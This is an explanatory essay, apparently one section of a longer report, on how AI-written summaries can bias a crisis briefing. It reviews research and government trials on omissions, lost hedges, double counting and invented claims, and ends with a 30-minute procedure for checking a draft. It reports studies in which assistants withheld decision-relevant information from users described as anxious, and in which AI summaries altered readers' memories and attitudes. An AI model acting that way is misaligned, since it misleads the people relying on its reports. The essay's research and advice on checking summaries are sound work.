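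Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deletions because a deleted line leaves no token for the attention mechanism to weigh. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show where to look and how many lines to find, which would help a person too.

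They also ran the reverse test, in which three models had to find lines from *Harry Potter* inserted into poems. All three scored about 99.5. The comparison probably exaggerates how much easier it is to find additions than gaps, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem whatever mechanism the reader uses.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published AbsenceBench scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. They may well do better, because reasoning raised the scores of both models that Fu and colleagues tested with and without it. But a high score would be weak evidence that a model can find what a briefing left out. An agent that can run code could find deleted lines by writing a simple program to compare the two files, but this wouldn't work on a summary, which rewords almost everything it keeps. AbsenceBench also counts every deleted line equally,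 so it doesn't test whether a model can judge which omissions matter.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at finding missing lines of poetry when the instructions came before the two texts (78.8) than when they came after (66.1), so a prompt that asks a model to look for omissions should open with that request.

### Learning what matters from old summaries

OmitEHR, the system that Lin and colleagues built, gets its sense of importance from clinicians' past choices. It deals with one kind of document, the narrative account of a hospital stay that a clinician writes when the patient leaves. It works as follows:

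1. GPT-5-mini compares every sentence in the notes from past stays with the clinician's own summary of that stay. It labels the sentence as directly stated, indirectly reflected or absent. The researchers did this for 5,000 stays and 2.9 million sentences, and 36 percent of the sentences fell into the first two groups.
2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict whether a clinician would have reflected a given sentence in the summary.
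3. For a new patient, that model ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks whether the new, machine-written summary covers each of the 100. Those it doesn't cover become candidate omissions.

The ranking step had an AUROC of 0.83, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen salient sentence above a randomly chosen non-salient one 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Asking GPT-5-mini directly which sentences mattered scored 0.81. A sentence's position in the record scored only 0.54, so a summarizer that neglects the middle of its input isn't just skipping unimportant sentences.

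The difference between 0.83 and 0.81 is small, and GPT-5-mini produced the labels behind both figures. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of clinicians. The clinicians' review of the 25 summaries is better evidence. They judged the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary without knowing which system had produced them:

| Source of the candidates | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
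|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 141 of 250 | 71 of 250 |
| GPT-5-mini ranks every sentence | 83 of 250 | 17 of 250 |

OmitEHR clearly did better, and a check took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. But the review measured only how many of the flagged sentences mattered. To find out how many omissions OmitEHR missed, the clinicians would have had to read whole records, about 580 sentences each. It probably missed quite a few, because an average stay in the test set had about 220 salient sentences by the labels' generous standard, and the system examines only 100. The clinicians also saw no decoys, such as sentences that the summary did cover, so nobody knows how readily they would have confirmed any sentence they were shown.

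A harbour city can't easily copy the method, because it won't have thousands of old briefings about poisoned water. It could train a model on briefings about floods and fires, but the model would learn what mattered in those emergencies. If earlier writers never mentioned water pressure, the model would learn to rank it low. This approach would tend to overlook facts that matter because the situation is new.

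### Changing one fact in the source

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, test whether a summary covers a fact chosen by the user. They alter that fact in the source, keep the summary fixed, and measure how much the summary's probability under a language model drops.

Let *S* be a summary of *T* tokens and *X* the source. The model gives each token of the summary a probability, based on the source and the earlier tokens. The average log-likelihood is

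ℓ(*S* | *X*) = (1/*T*) × Σₜ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *X*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁)

If *X*′ is the source with one fact changed, the summary's dependence on that fact is

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Suppose the user changes "low water pressure" in the field report to "old pipes". With invented numbers, two summaries might respond like this:

| Summary | ℓ, original report | ℓ, altered report | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
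| "Filters worked in 18 of 20 homes but failed at low water pressure" | −1.20 | −1.65 | 0.45 |
| "Filters worked in 18 of 20 homes" | −1.10 | −1.12 | 0.02 |

The first summary fits the altered report badly, so it depends on the fact. The second summary's fit hardly changes, which suggests that it leaves the fact out. Averaging Δ over two or three alterations makes the result depend less on the choice of replacement.

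Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, mostly from different meetings. In each pair, one summary contained the chosen fact and the other lacked it. The method's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 across four open-weight models, while the best text-only method they tried reached 0.64. As a control, they swapped in alterations meant for other facts, and the scores fell almost to chance, so the method does respond to the chosen fact.

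The likelihood also changed when the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning. After they subtracted that effect, AUROC dropped to between 0.59 and 0.62, about the level of the text-only method. This weakness would matter a great deal for a briefing, which rewords its sources heavily.

The test conditions were also easy. The researchers made the omissions by rule, and the models saw at most 3,500 characters of source text, perhaps 600 words. In the harbour reports, the same fact may appear several times. If a user altered the environment office's cable in one report, two others would still contain the original, and the summary's likelihood might barely change even if the summary covered the cable. Some commercial models also don't give users the token probabilities that the calculation needs. For now, a person who already has a list of facts can check the page for them faster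 and more reliably than the calculation can.

### Whether readers notice

Nobody would need these tools if readers could sense that something was missing. The evidence on that is indirect, but it isn't encouraging.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, asked language models to summarize videos of a car hitting a pedestrian, and most of the summaries omitted the collision. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers used two nearly identical animated clips and two consumer AI systems, and 19 of the 20 summaries left the collision out. The collision is the only important event in one of the clips, which lasts 25 seconds.

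This result is startling, but it isn't an omission rate for briefings, because all 20 summaries describe essentially one scene and the sources were videos. A model may have failed to recognize the collision in the images, which is a different fault from reading a report of a collision and leaving it out.

The second part of the study tested people's memory. About 330 participants watched the accident and read a summary of it 24 to 48 hours later, according to 商傳媒's *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶 喬治城大學研究示警法律應用風險* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that accuracy on the memory test was 84 percent among those who had read an accurate summary and 45 percent among those who had read a misleading one. Telling people that AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did their trust in AI.

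*ChatGPT peut modifier vos souvenirs* (Adrien, 2026) describes the misleading summary as containing a single false detail. The memory test therefore concerned a false claim, not an omission, and doesn't show that witnesses would forget the collision if a summary left it out.

In an earlier experiment, as PsyPost describes it, participants read an article, for example about elections in Thailand. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary by GPT-4o, and others discussed the article with the model. People who received misleading summaries or chats later remembered less of the true information from the article, according to Deccan Herald. Each group had only 36 people, but the result suggests that someone who skims the reports, reads the briefing and then tries to recall what was missing is relying on a memory that the briefing may have changed. The mayor hasn't read the reports, and so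 has no memory of them to compare with the briefing.

Polishing a text can make readers trust it more without adding any evidence. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with a background in machine learning or a related field to rate research abstracts. Each abstract had three versions: the researchers' original, one that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from the full paper, and the original after the same model had edited it. Participants couldn't reliably tell which was which, though they were confident in their guesses. They rated the edited version highest for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the one the model wrote from the paper lowest.

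The model had only the original abstract and the paper's title when it edited, so it couldn't have added evidence about the research, but the ratings still rose. Participants also judged abstracts differently depending on who they believed had written them, whether or not that belief was correct. One question was whether the abstract provided a clear summary of the results, and an abstract that leaves out a failed experiment can easily score well on it. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, so the low ratings for the abstracts it wrote itself may not apply to current models.

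Distrusting AI summaries doesn't protect readers much, because they may rely on the summaries without realizing it. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews said they preferred the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as more influential.

### A list made before reading the briefing

The most usable check can be done by hand. As in the shuffling test, someone who understands the decision lists the facts that could change it, with the source of each, before anyone opens the briefing. About 15 facts is a sensible limit, since the page holds only 25 sentences. The list has to come first because reading the briefing will influence which facts seem important.

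Ideally two people make separate lists and combine them. In the OmitEHR review, the two clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed, so one person's list will probably lack things a colleague would consider essential. Four people can split the 32 reports and finish reading in under three hours.

If there isn't time for that, a model can propose the list, one report at a time. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gives some support for making this a separate step. It tested assistants that left out information that mattered to the user's decision when their stored notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers. A one-line instruction never to omit such information mostly produced a disclaimer. Having the model first list what the user must know, without seeing the notes about the user, restored the missing information. The study tested answers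 to individual users, not summaries of reports, but the lesson is easy enough to apply here. The model that drafts the list shouldn't be told that the mayor prefers short summaries. A person should still edit the list, because the model may miss the same facts there as in the summary.

Then someone compares the list with the briefing and marks each fact as present, weakened or missing:

| Must-include fact | What the briefing has | Mark |
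|---|---|---|
| Fire crew saw liquid running from a side pipe at 09:00 | "At 09:00 a fire crew reported liquid still running from a side pipe" | Present |
| Hospital has clean water for 12 hours | "The hospital is monitoring its water supply" | Weakened |
| Filters failed in two homes with low water pressure | Nothing | Missing |
| Anonymous post: possible second leak upriver | Nothing | Missing |

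A fact is "weakened" when the summary mentions its topic but omits the part that affects the decision. The hospital sentence would pass a quick check, and a model judge might well accept it, but a mayor who reads it won't know that the tankers have to arrive by evening. A fact that has lost its "probably" or its caveat also counts as weakened.

The person responsible for the briefing still has to decide what to do with the marked items. The water pressure finding should go back in, copied from the field report. The anonymous post is a harder call, and it may be reasonable to leave it out. In that case the page can end with a short line such as "Not included: one unconfirmed post about a second leak upriver." This shows the mayor that there is a gap to ask about, roughly as the "missing line" marker showed the models in AbsenceBench that there was a gap.

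## Which distortion would most bias a crisis briefing

Shuffling the reports, comparing hedges, tracing origins, checking support and listing must-include facts would take a small team hours. If the mayor wants the page in 30 minutes, the team should first check for the distortion most likely to cause a wrong decision. There is little direct evidence on which distortion that is. Researchers and governments have tested model-written summaries of emergency, intelligence and policy documents, but none of these tests measured what a leader decided after reading one.

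### Tests on emergency reports

Situation reports, the dated updates that aid agencies use to coordinate disaster response, are the documents most like a crisis briefing. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 professional reports with 261 that two DeepSeek models wrote from tweets about the same five disasters. A model listed the kinds of information in the professional reports on Cyclone Idai, and Kumar approved a final list of 15 topics, such as casualties, displacement and access constraints. Model judges then scored every report from 0 to 1 on how fully it covered the topics.

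The judge that agreed best with Kumar's own ratings gave the best group of machine-written reports on Idai 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference well within chance. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher. On the three disasters with the most data, the machine-written reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in official reports from the same day. They also gave their own date, issuing organization and report number less often, and the headings did not reveal these omissions.

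Most of the missing figures were never in the tweets. Exact matching found 14 to 20 percent of the official figures in the tweets, but when Kumar checked 25 of these matches by hand, 21 were coincidences. Of 50 figures the software had marked absent, 5 were present. After correcting for both kinds of error, the estimated share of official figures in the tweets is about 11 percent. No model can recover a figure that its sources don't contain, so the main lesson is about which documents to include in the input.

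The test also can't detect when a summary drops hedges. None of the 15 topics covers hedging, because the software split the hedging of unconfirmed figures across several small groups of codes, and Kumar reviewed only the 25 largest groups. A model could turn every "unconfirmed" death toll into a definite one and still get full marks for covering casualties.

Other evidence from humanitarian work is more favorable. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) evaluated a fully automatic system with help from five experts from UNICEF and Data Friendly Space. Humanitarian professionals consistently rated the system's reports as better and more actionable than those of alternative systems. However, the five experts had also advised on the design, and a report that seems actionable can still lead to the wrong action.

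### Tests on intelligence and policy documents

Open-source intelligence is the analysis of publicly available information, such as news and social media posts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI for this and related work. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system hallucinated on such material. The system's rate was 4 percent, under favorable conditions that others can't reproduce.

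The review also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. GPT-4o scored 91 percent on multiple-choice cybersecurity questions, on which human experts averaged 72 percent. But when other researchers had models do threat analysts' work, from sorting raw material to drafting reports, no model's reports were good enough for the analysts. Tests of policy summaries also omit part of the real work. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026) leaves claims that span several documents to future work, and a crisis briefing consists largely of such claims.

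In the best-known government trial, now dated, Amazon Web Services tested Llama2-70B in early 2024 for Australia's securities regulator, ASIC. The model summarized only five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five assessors gave the human summaries 61 points out of 75 and the model's 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). The assessors complained that the model's summaries missed key points and emphasized strange things. The testers had only a week to adjust the model and its prompts, and better models came out during the trial.

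A more recent result looks worse. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, tried six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that fewer than 3 percent of the results met the service's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. The figure therefore doesn't separate false statements from clumsy writing. The service's director, Karen Donfried, presented the figure while asking for $1.6 million a year for AI staff and a more specialized model.

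### The nearest thing to a test of decisions

The UK Home Office has come closest to measuring how summaries affect decisions. In a 2024 pilot, it gave asylum caseworkers model-written summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that sampled decisions passed quality review about as often with the summaries as without them.

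That is reassuring about the pilot, but it shows little about distorted summaries. Specialists had checked every summary first and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The caseworkers also still had the transcripts. They reviewed each one 23 minutes (32 percent) faster, which implies that they still spent about 49 minutes on it, longer than the mayor will spend on any of the 32 reports.

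Caseworkers across the asylum system have used the tool since April 2026, and checks on live summaries look worse. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 (22 percent) failed. The marking form is unpublished, so a stricter standard may explain part of the increase. Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that specialists checked 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The minister, Norris (2026), replied in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the tool only assists caseworkers and can't decide a claim. How much a faulty summary matters depends largely on whether caseworkers still read the transcripts, and Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision maker "actually reads".

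Other British trials measured speed or satisfaction. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), from the housing ministry, reports that a tool cut the time needed to analyse planning consultation responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. At DBT, the trade department, 72 percent of staff who kept diaries of their Microsoft Copilot use were satisfied with it. Legal and policy staff found it less suitable, and one pointed out that every word in legal text has to be right.

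Experiments outside government show that summaries can change what readers think. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search results on disputed public issues. Those who saw an AI summary reported attitudes and policy preferences closer to its stance than people who saw none did. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (2025) judges financial texts by the investment decisions they lead to. Model investors given reports on the day's market close made better decisions when people had written the reports. Neither study tested a leader in a crisis or compared the distortions with one another.

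### Five criteria

Without a direct measurement, the distortions can still be compared on five criteria:

1. Frequency is how often the distortion occurs on a page.
2. Size is how far one instance moves the reader's estimate.
3. Consistent direction matters because errors that lean one way add up, while errors in both directions partly cancel.
4. Sharing is the extent to which other models, and the sources themselves, make the same error. If they do, a second opinion will seem to confirm it.
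5. Difficulty of detection depends on whether the reader, or a quick check, would reveal the error.

### A worked example

Suppose the mayor needs to know whether the poisoning was an attack or an accident. The odds of an attack are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of an accident. If we estimate from past incidents that the chance of an attack is 30 percent, the prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43.

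A report's likelihood ratio is the chance of getting that report if there was an attack, divided by the chance of getting it if there wasn't. If a guard would write "the lock may have been forced" after 30 percent of attacks and 20 percent of accidents, the ratio is 1.5. When the reports are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds after the reports = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a chance. With five independent hedged reports, each with a ratio of 1.5, the odds are 0.43 × 1.5⁵ = 3.25, which is a 76 percent chance of an attack. Now suppose that a reader who sees one of these claims without its hedge treats it as twice as strong, with a ratio of 3. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the distortions compare:

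| What happens in the summary | Odds of an attack | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All five reports appear as written | 3.25 | 76 |
| Two hedges disappear | 13.0 | 93 |
| One report disappears | 2.17 | 68 |
| An invented report of strength 3 points to an attack | 9.76 | 91 |
| An invented report of strength 3 points to an accident | 1.08 | 52 |

If three of the five reports share one origin, the mayor has only three independent reports, and the correct estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 59 percent. A summary that double counts by presenting all five as separate still leads the mayor to estimate 76 percent.

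Losing two hedges out of five is realistic, since models in the medical benchmark *Possible or Definite?* turned about two in five of the uncertain statements they kept into definite ones. The doubling in strength is harder to justify, but *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) gives it some support. People accepted 59 percent of an AI partner's wrong statements without hedges and 34 percent with them, so the odds of acceptance were 2.8 times as high without a hedge. However, the comparison included only 36 hedged statements, and it measured whether people accepted a statement, not how much weight they gave it as evidence.

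Now add a sixth report. A laboratory has examined the plant's broken valve and found that it corroded through, a result 20 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. This report divides the odds by 20:

| What happens in the summary | Chance of an attack (%) |
|---|---|
| All six reports appear as written | 14 |
| Two hedges disappear | 39 |
| Three hedges disappear | 57 |
| The laboratory report disappears | 76 |
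| All five hedges disappear, but the laboratory report stays | 84 |

Lost caveats are therefore the most harmful distortion when the evidence is spread over many modest reports, and omission is the most harmful when one report is decisive. Losing the laboratory report moves the odds further than losing four hedges does. A summary that makes both errors, omitting the laboratory report and two of the hedges, leads to a probability of 93 percent when the right answer is 14 percent.

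The frequency of each error also matters. Suppose the mayor will order a security lockdown if the chance of an attack is above 50 percent. Omitting the laboratory report always triggers the lockdown. If the summary includes the report, three hedges have to disappear to trigger it, which would happen 32 percent of the time if each hedge independently had a 40 percent chance of disappearing. Lost hedges would then cause more false alarms than omission would, unless the model left out the laboratory report in about a third of its summaries. Nobody has measured that omission rate, and a strong model might well identify the report as important.

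### The case for each distortion

An unsupported claim can bias a briefing by any amount. "Divers found a severed lock on the intake" might multiply the odds by 50, and no source would contradict it. Such claims are also fairly common, although measured rates vary widely. The direction of these claims matters a great deal, but nobody has shown that models' inventions lean one way. In Kumar's test, 85 to 90 percent of the figures in the machine-written reports matched numbers in the day's tweets, and 24 of the 25 matches checked by hand were genuine, so the models mostly repeated figures instead of inventing them. An invented claim is also visible in the briefing, so the mayor can ask where it came from.

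Double counting is the distortion that different readers are most likely to share, because the error already exists in the sources. Any model or person who reads five articles based on one cable can count them as five independent reports. *Causal Evidence Extraction and Triangulation in Crisis Reports using Large Language Models* (2026) compares humanitarian reports from different sources to avoid relying on any one of them, but acknowledges that the reporting system itself has biases, such as uneven geographic coverage. Comparing reports won't remove a bias that they share.

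The error grows quickly with the number of copies. Three copies counted as separate reports inflate the odds by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. Ten inflate them by 1.5⁹, or about 38, which is a larger factor than the laboratory report contributes. The error always favors the most repeated claim, which may be true. Many copies are also easy to recognize when someone checks, because they name the same official or agency. This distortion could be the worst one in a crisis, but only if most of the reports rewrite a single announcement.

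Lost hedges and widened conclusions meet most of the criteria. In most tests, models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and they broadened conclusions far more often than they narrowed them. Asking for advice or a verdict can make both problems worse. Officials and journalists remove hedges too, so the error is widely shared. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* reports that giving the model retrieved passages from a transcript, instead of a summary, also reduced conversational hedges. The reader can't tell that a hedge is missing, because a sentence without "probably" looks complete.

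Losing one hedge moves the estimate only modestly, so the case for lost hedges as the most biasing distortion depends on several disappearing together. The rate of loss also varies with the source text. A briefing may lose more hedges when it is made from phone notes and social media posts than when it is made from formal laboratory reports.

The argument for omission is that it can be large and hard to detect. *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* points out that a summary can look faithful while leaving out a material risk. Position bias and long inputs make this more likely. But most omissions are harmless, and leaving out an ordinary report in the example moved the answer only from 76 to 68 percent. Omissions also don't consistently bias the answer in one direction unless the model drops whatever disagrees with the majority, as it might drop a single laboratory report that contradicts five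 witnesses.

If bias means consistent error in one direction, dropped hedges and overgeneralized conclusions are the most likely to bias a crisis briefing. Omission is more dangerous as a single error. The team usually can't tell from the draft which of these problems it has, because the decisive report may be missing.

### Would human staff do better?

Human staff also distort evidence, as officials did in the Iraq white paper. The professional situation reports in Kumar's study had average coverage scores of only 0.71 to 0.85 on the three main disasters, partly because short reports aren't meant to include everything.

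This is a good reason to put human-written briefings through the same checks, while still checking a model's drafts. If four analysts each summarize eight reports, one may cut every "probably" while another keeps them, but a single model would have the same tendencies across all 32. An analyst who has been on the phone to the plant all night may also know things that never reached a document. But the Iraq case shows that colleagues under the same pressure can all err in the same direction. Nobody appears to have compared people and current models on the same crisis documents with the same deadline, so we don't know which is safer.

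### Do newer models solve the problem?

Newer models make fewer of some errors. A fact's position in a document now matters little when a strong model answers a specific question, and Llama2-70B's poor score in the Australian trial is almost no evidence of how Claude Fable 5.2 would perform.

But a lower error rate doesn't remove a bias in one direction. If models lost one hedge in five instead of two in five, the first example would give 87 percent instead of 93, still above the correct 76. Better models also can't supply information that nobody gave them, such as the official figures in Kumar's test.

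Governments don't always use the newest models. Open Rights Group describes the asylum tools as running on GPT-4o two years after its 2024 release. A team that is counting on newer models to distort less should first find out which model produced its summary.

### Thirty minutes

Suppose four people have half an hour, a draft that none of them has opened, and searchable copies of the 32 reports. Nobody has tested which order of checks works best, so the order here is based on the criteria. It leaves out shuffling the reports, because that would require comparing several drafts and would reveal only omissions that depend on the order of the reports. The team should start an automatic support checker first and let it run in the background.

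1. Two minutes: confirm the decision. According to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*, when a deadline is too short for a full memo, the service may call the office that asked and find out what its boss urgently needs to know. The mayor's team can do the same. If the only question tonight is whether to order a lockdown, the team can ignore every claim that doesn't bear on it.

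2. Ten minutes: look for decisive evidence before anyone opens the draft. A model takes each report in a separate session and copies out the sentence that would most affect the decision, whichever way it points. At 20 words each, the 32 sentences take under three minutes to read. The team uses the remaining time to open the most important reports and to skim a few others in case the model chose badly. This comes first because one missing report can overturn the conclusion.

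3. Three minutes: compare those facts with the draft, and copy any missing or weakened ones back in from the reports. It has to happen before the detailed checking, since a restored laboratory report may change which claims the decision depends on.

4. Eight minutes: put the four or five claims that matter most beside their source passages. Each person takes one or two and compares the hedge, the place, the number and the date. Lost hedges and widened conclusions are the errors most likely to lean one way, and the same comparison also catches unsupported claims. Kumar gives similar advice for machine-written situation reports, which is to check the figures, dates and sources instead of the headings.

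5. Five minutes: trace any claim that the draft describes as confirmed, or attributes to several sources. The team looks for a shared official, cable or news agency and corrects the count. This check comes later because it takes longer per claim, and because it matters only where the number of sources affects the decision. If most of the reports seem to rewrite one announcement, the team should do it before the previous check.

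6. Two minutes: look at the support checker's flags on the remaining claims, then add a line naming the important claims that nobody had time to check. Unsupported claims outside the main conclusions come last because they are less likely to change the decision and the mayor can see and question them. The line should be specific, such as "We have not confirmed who owns the valve." A general warning that AI wrote the page would probably achieve less. In *First Impressions*, the summaries often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.
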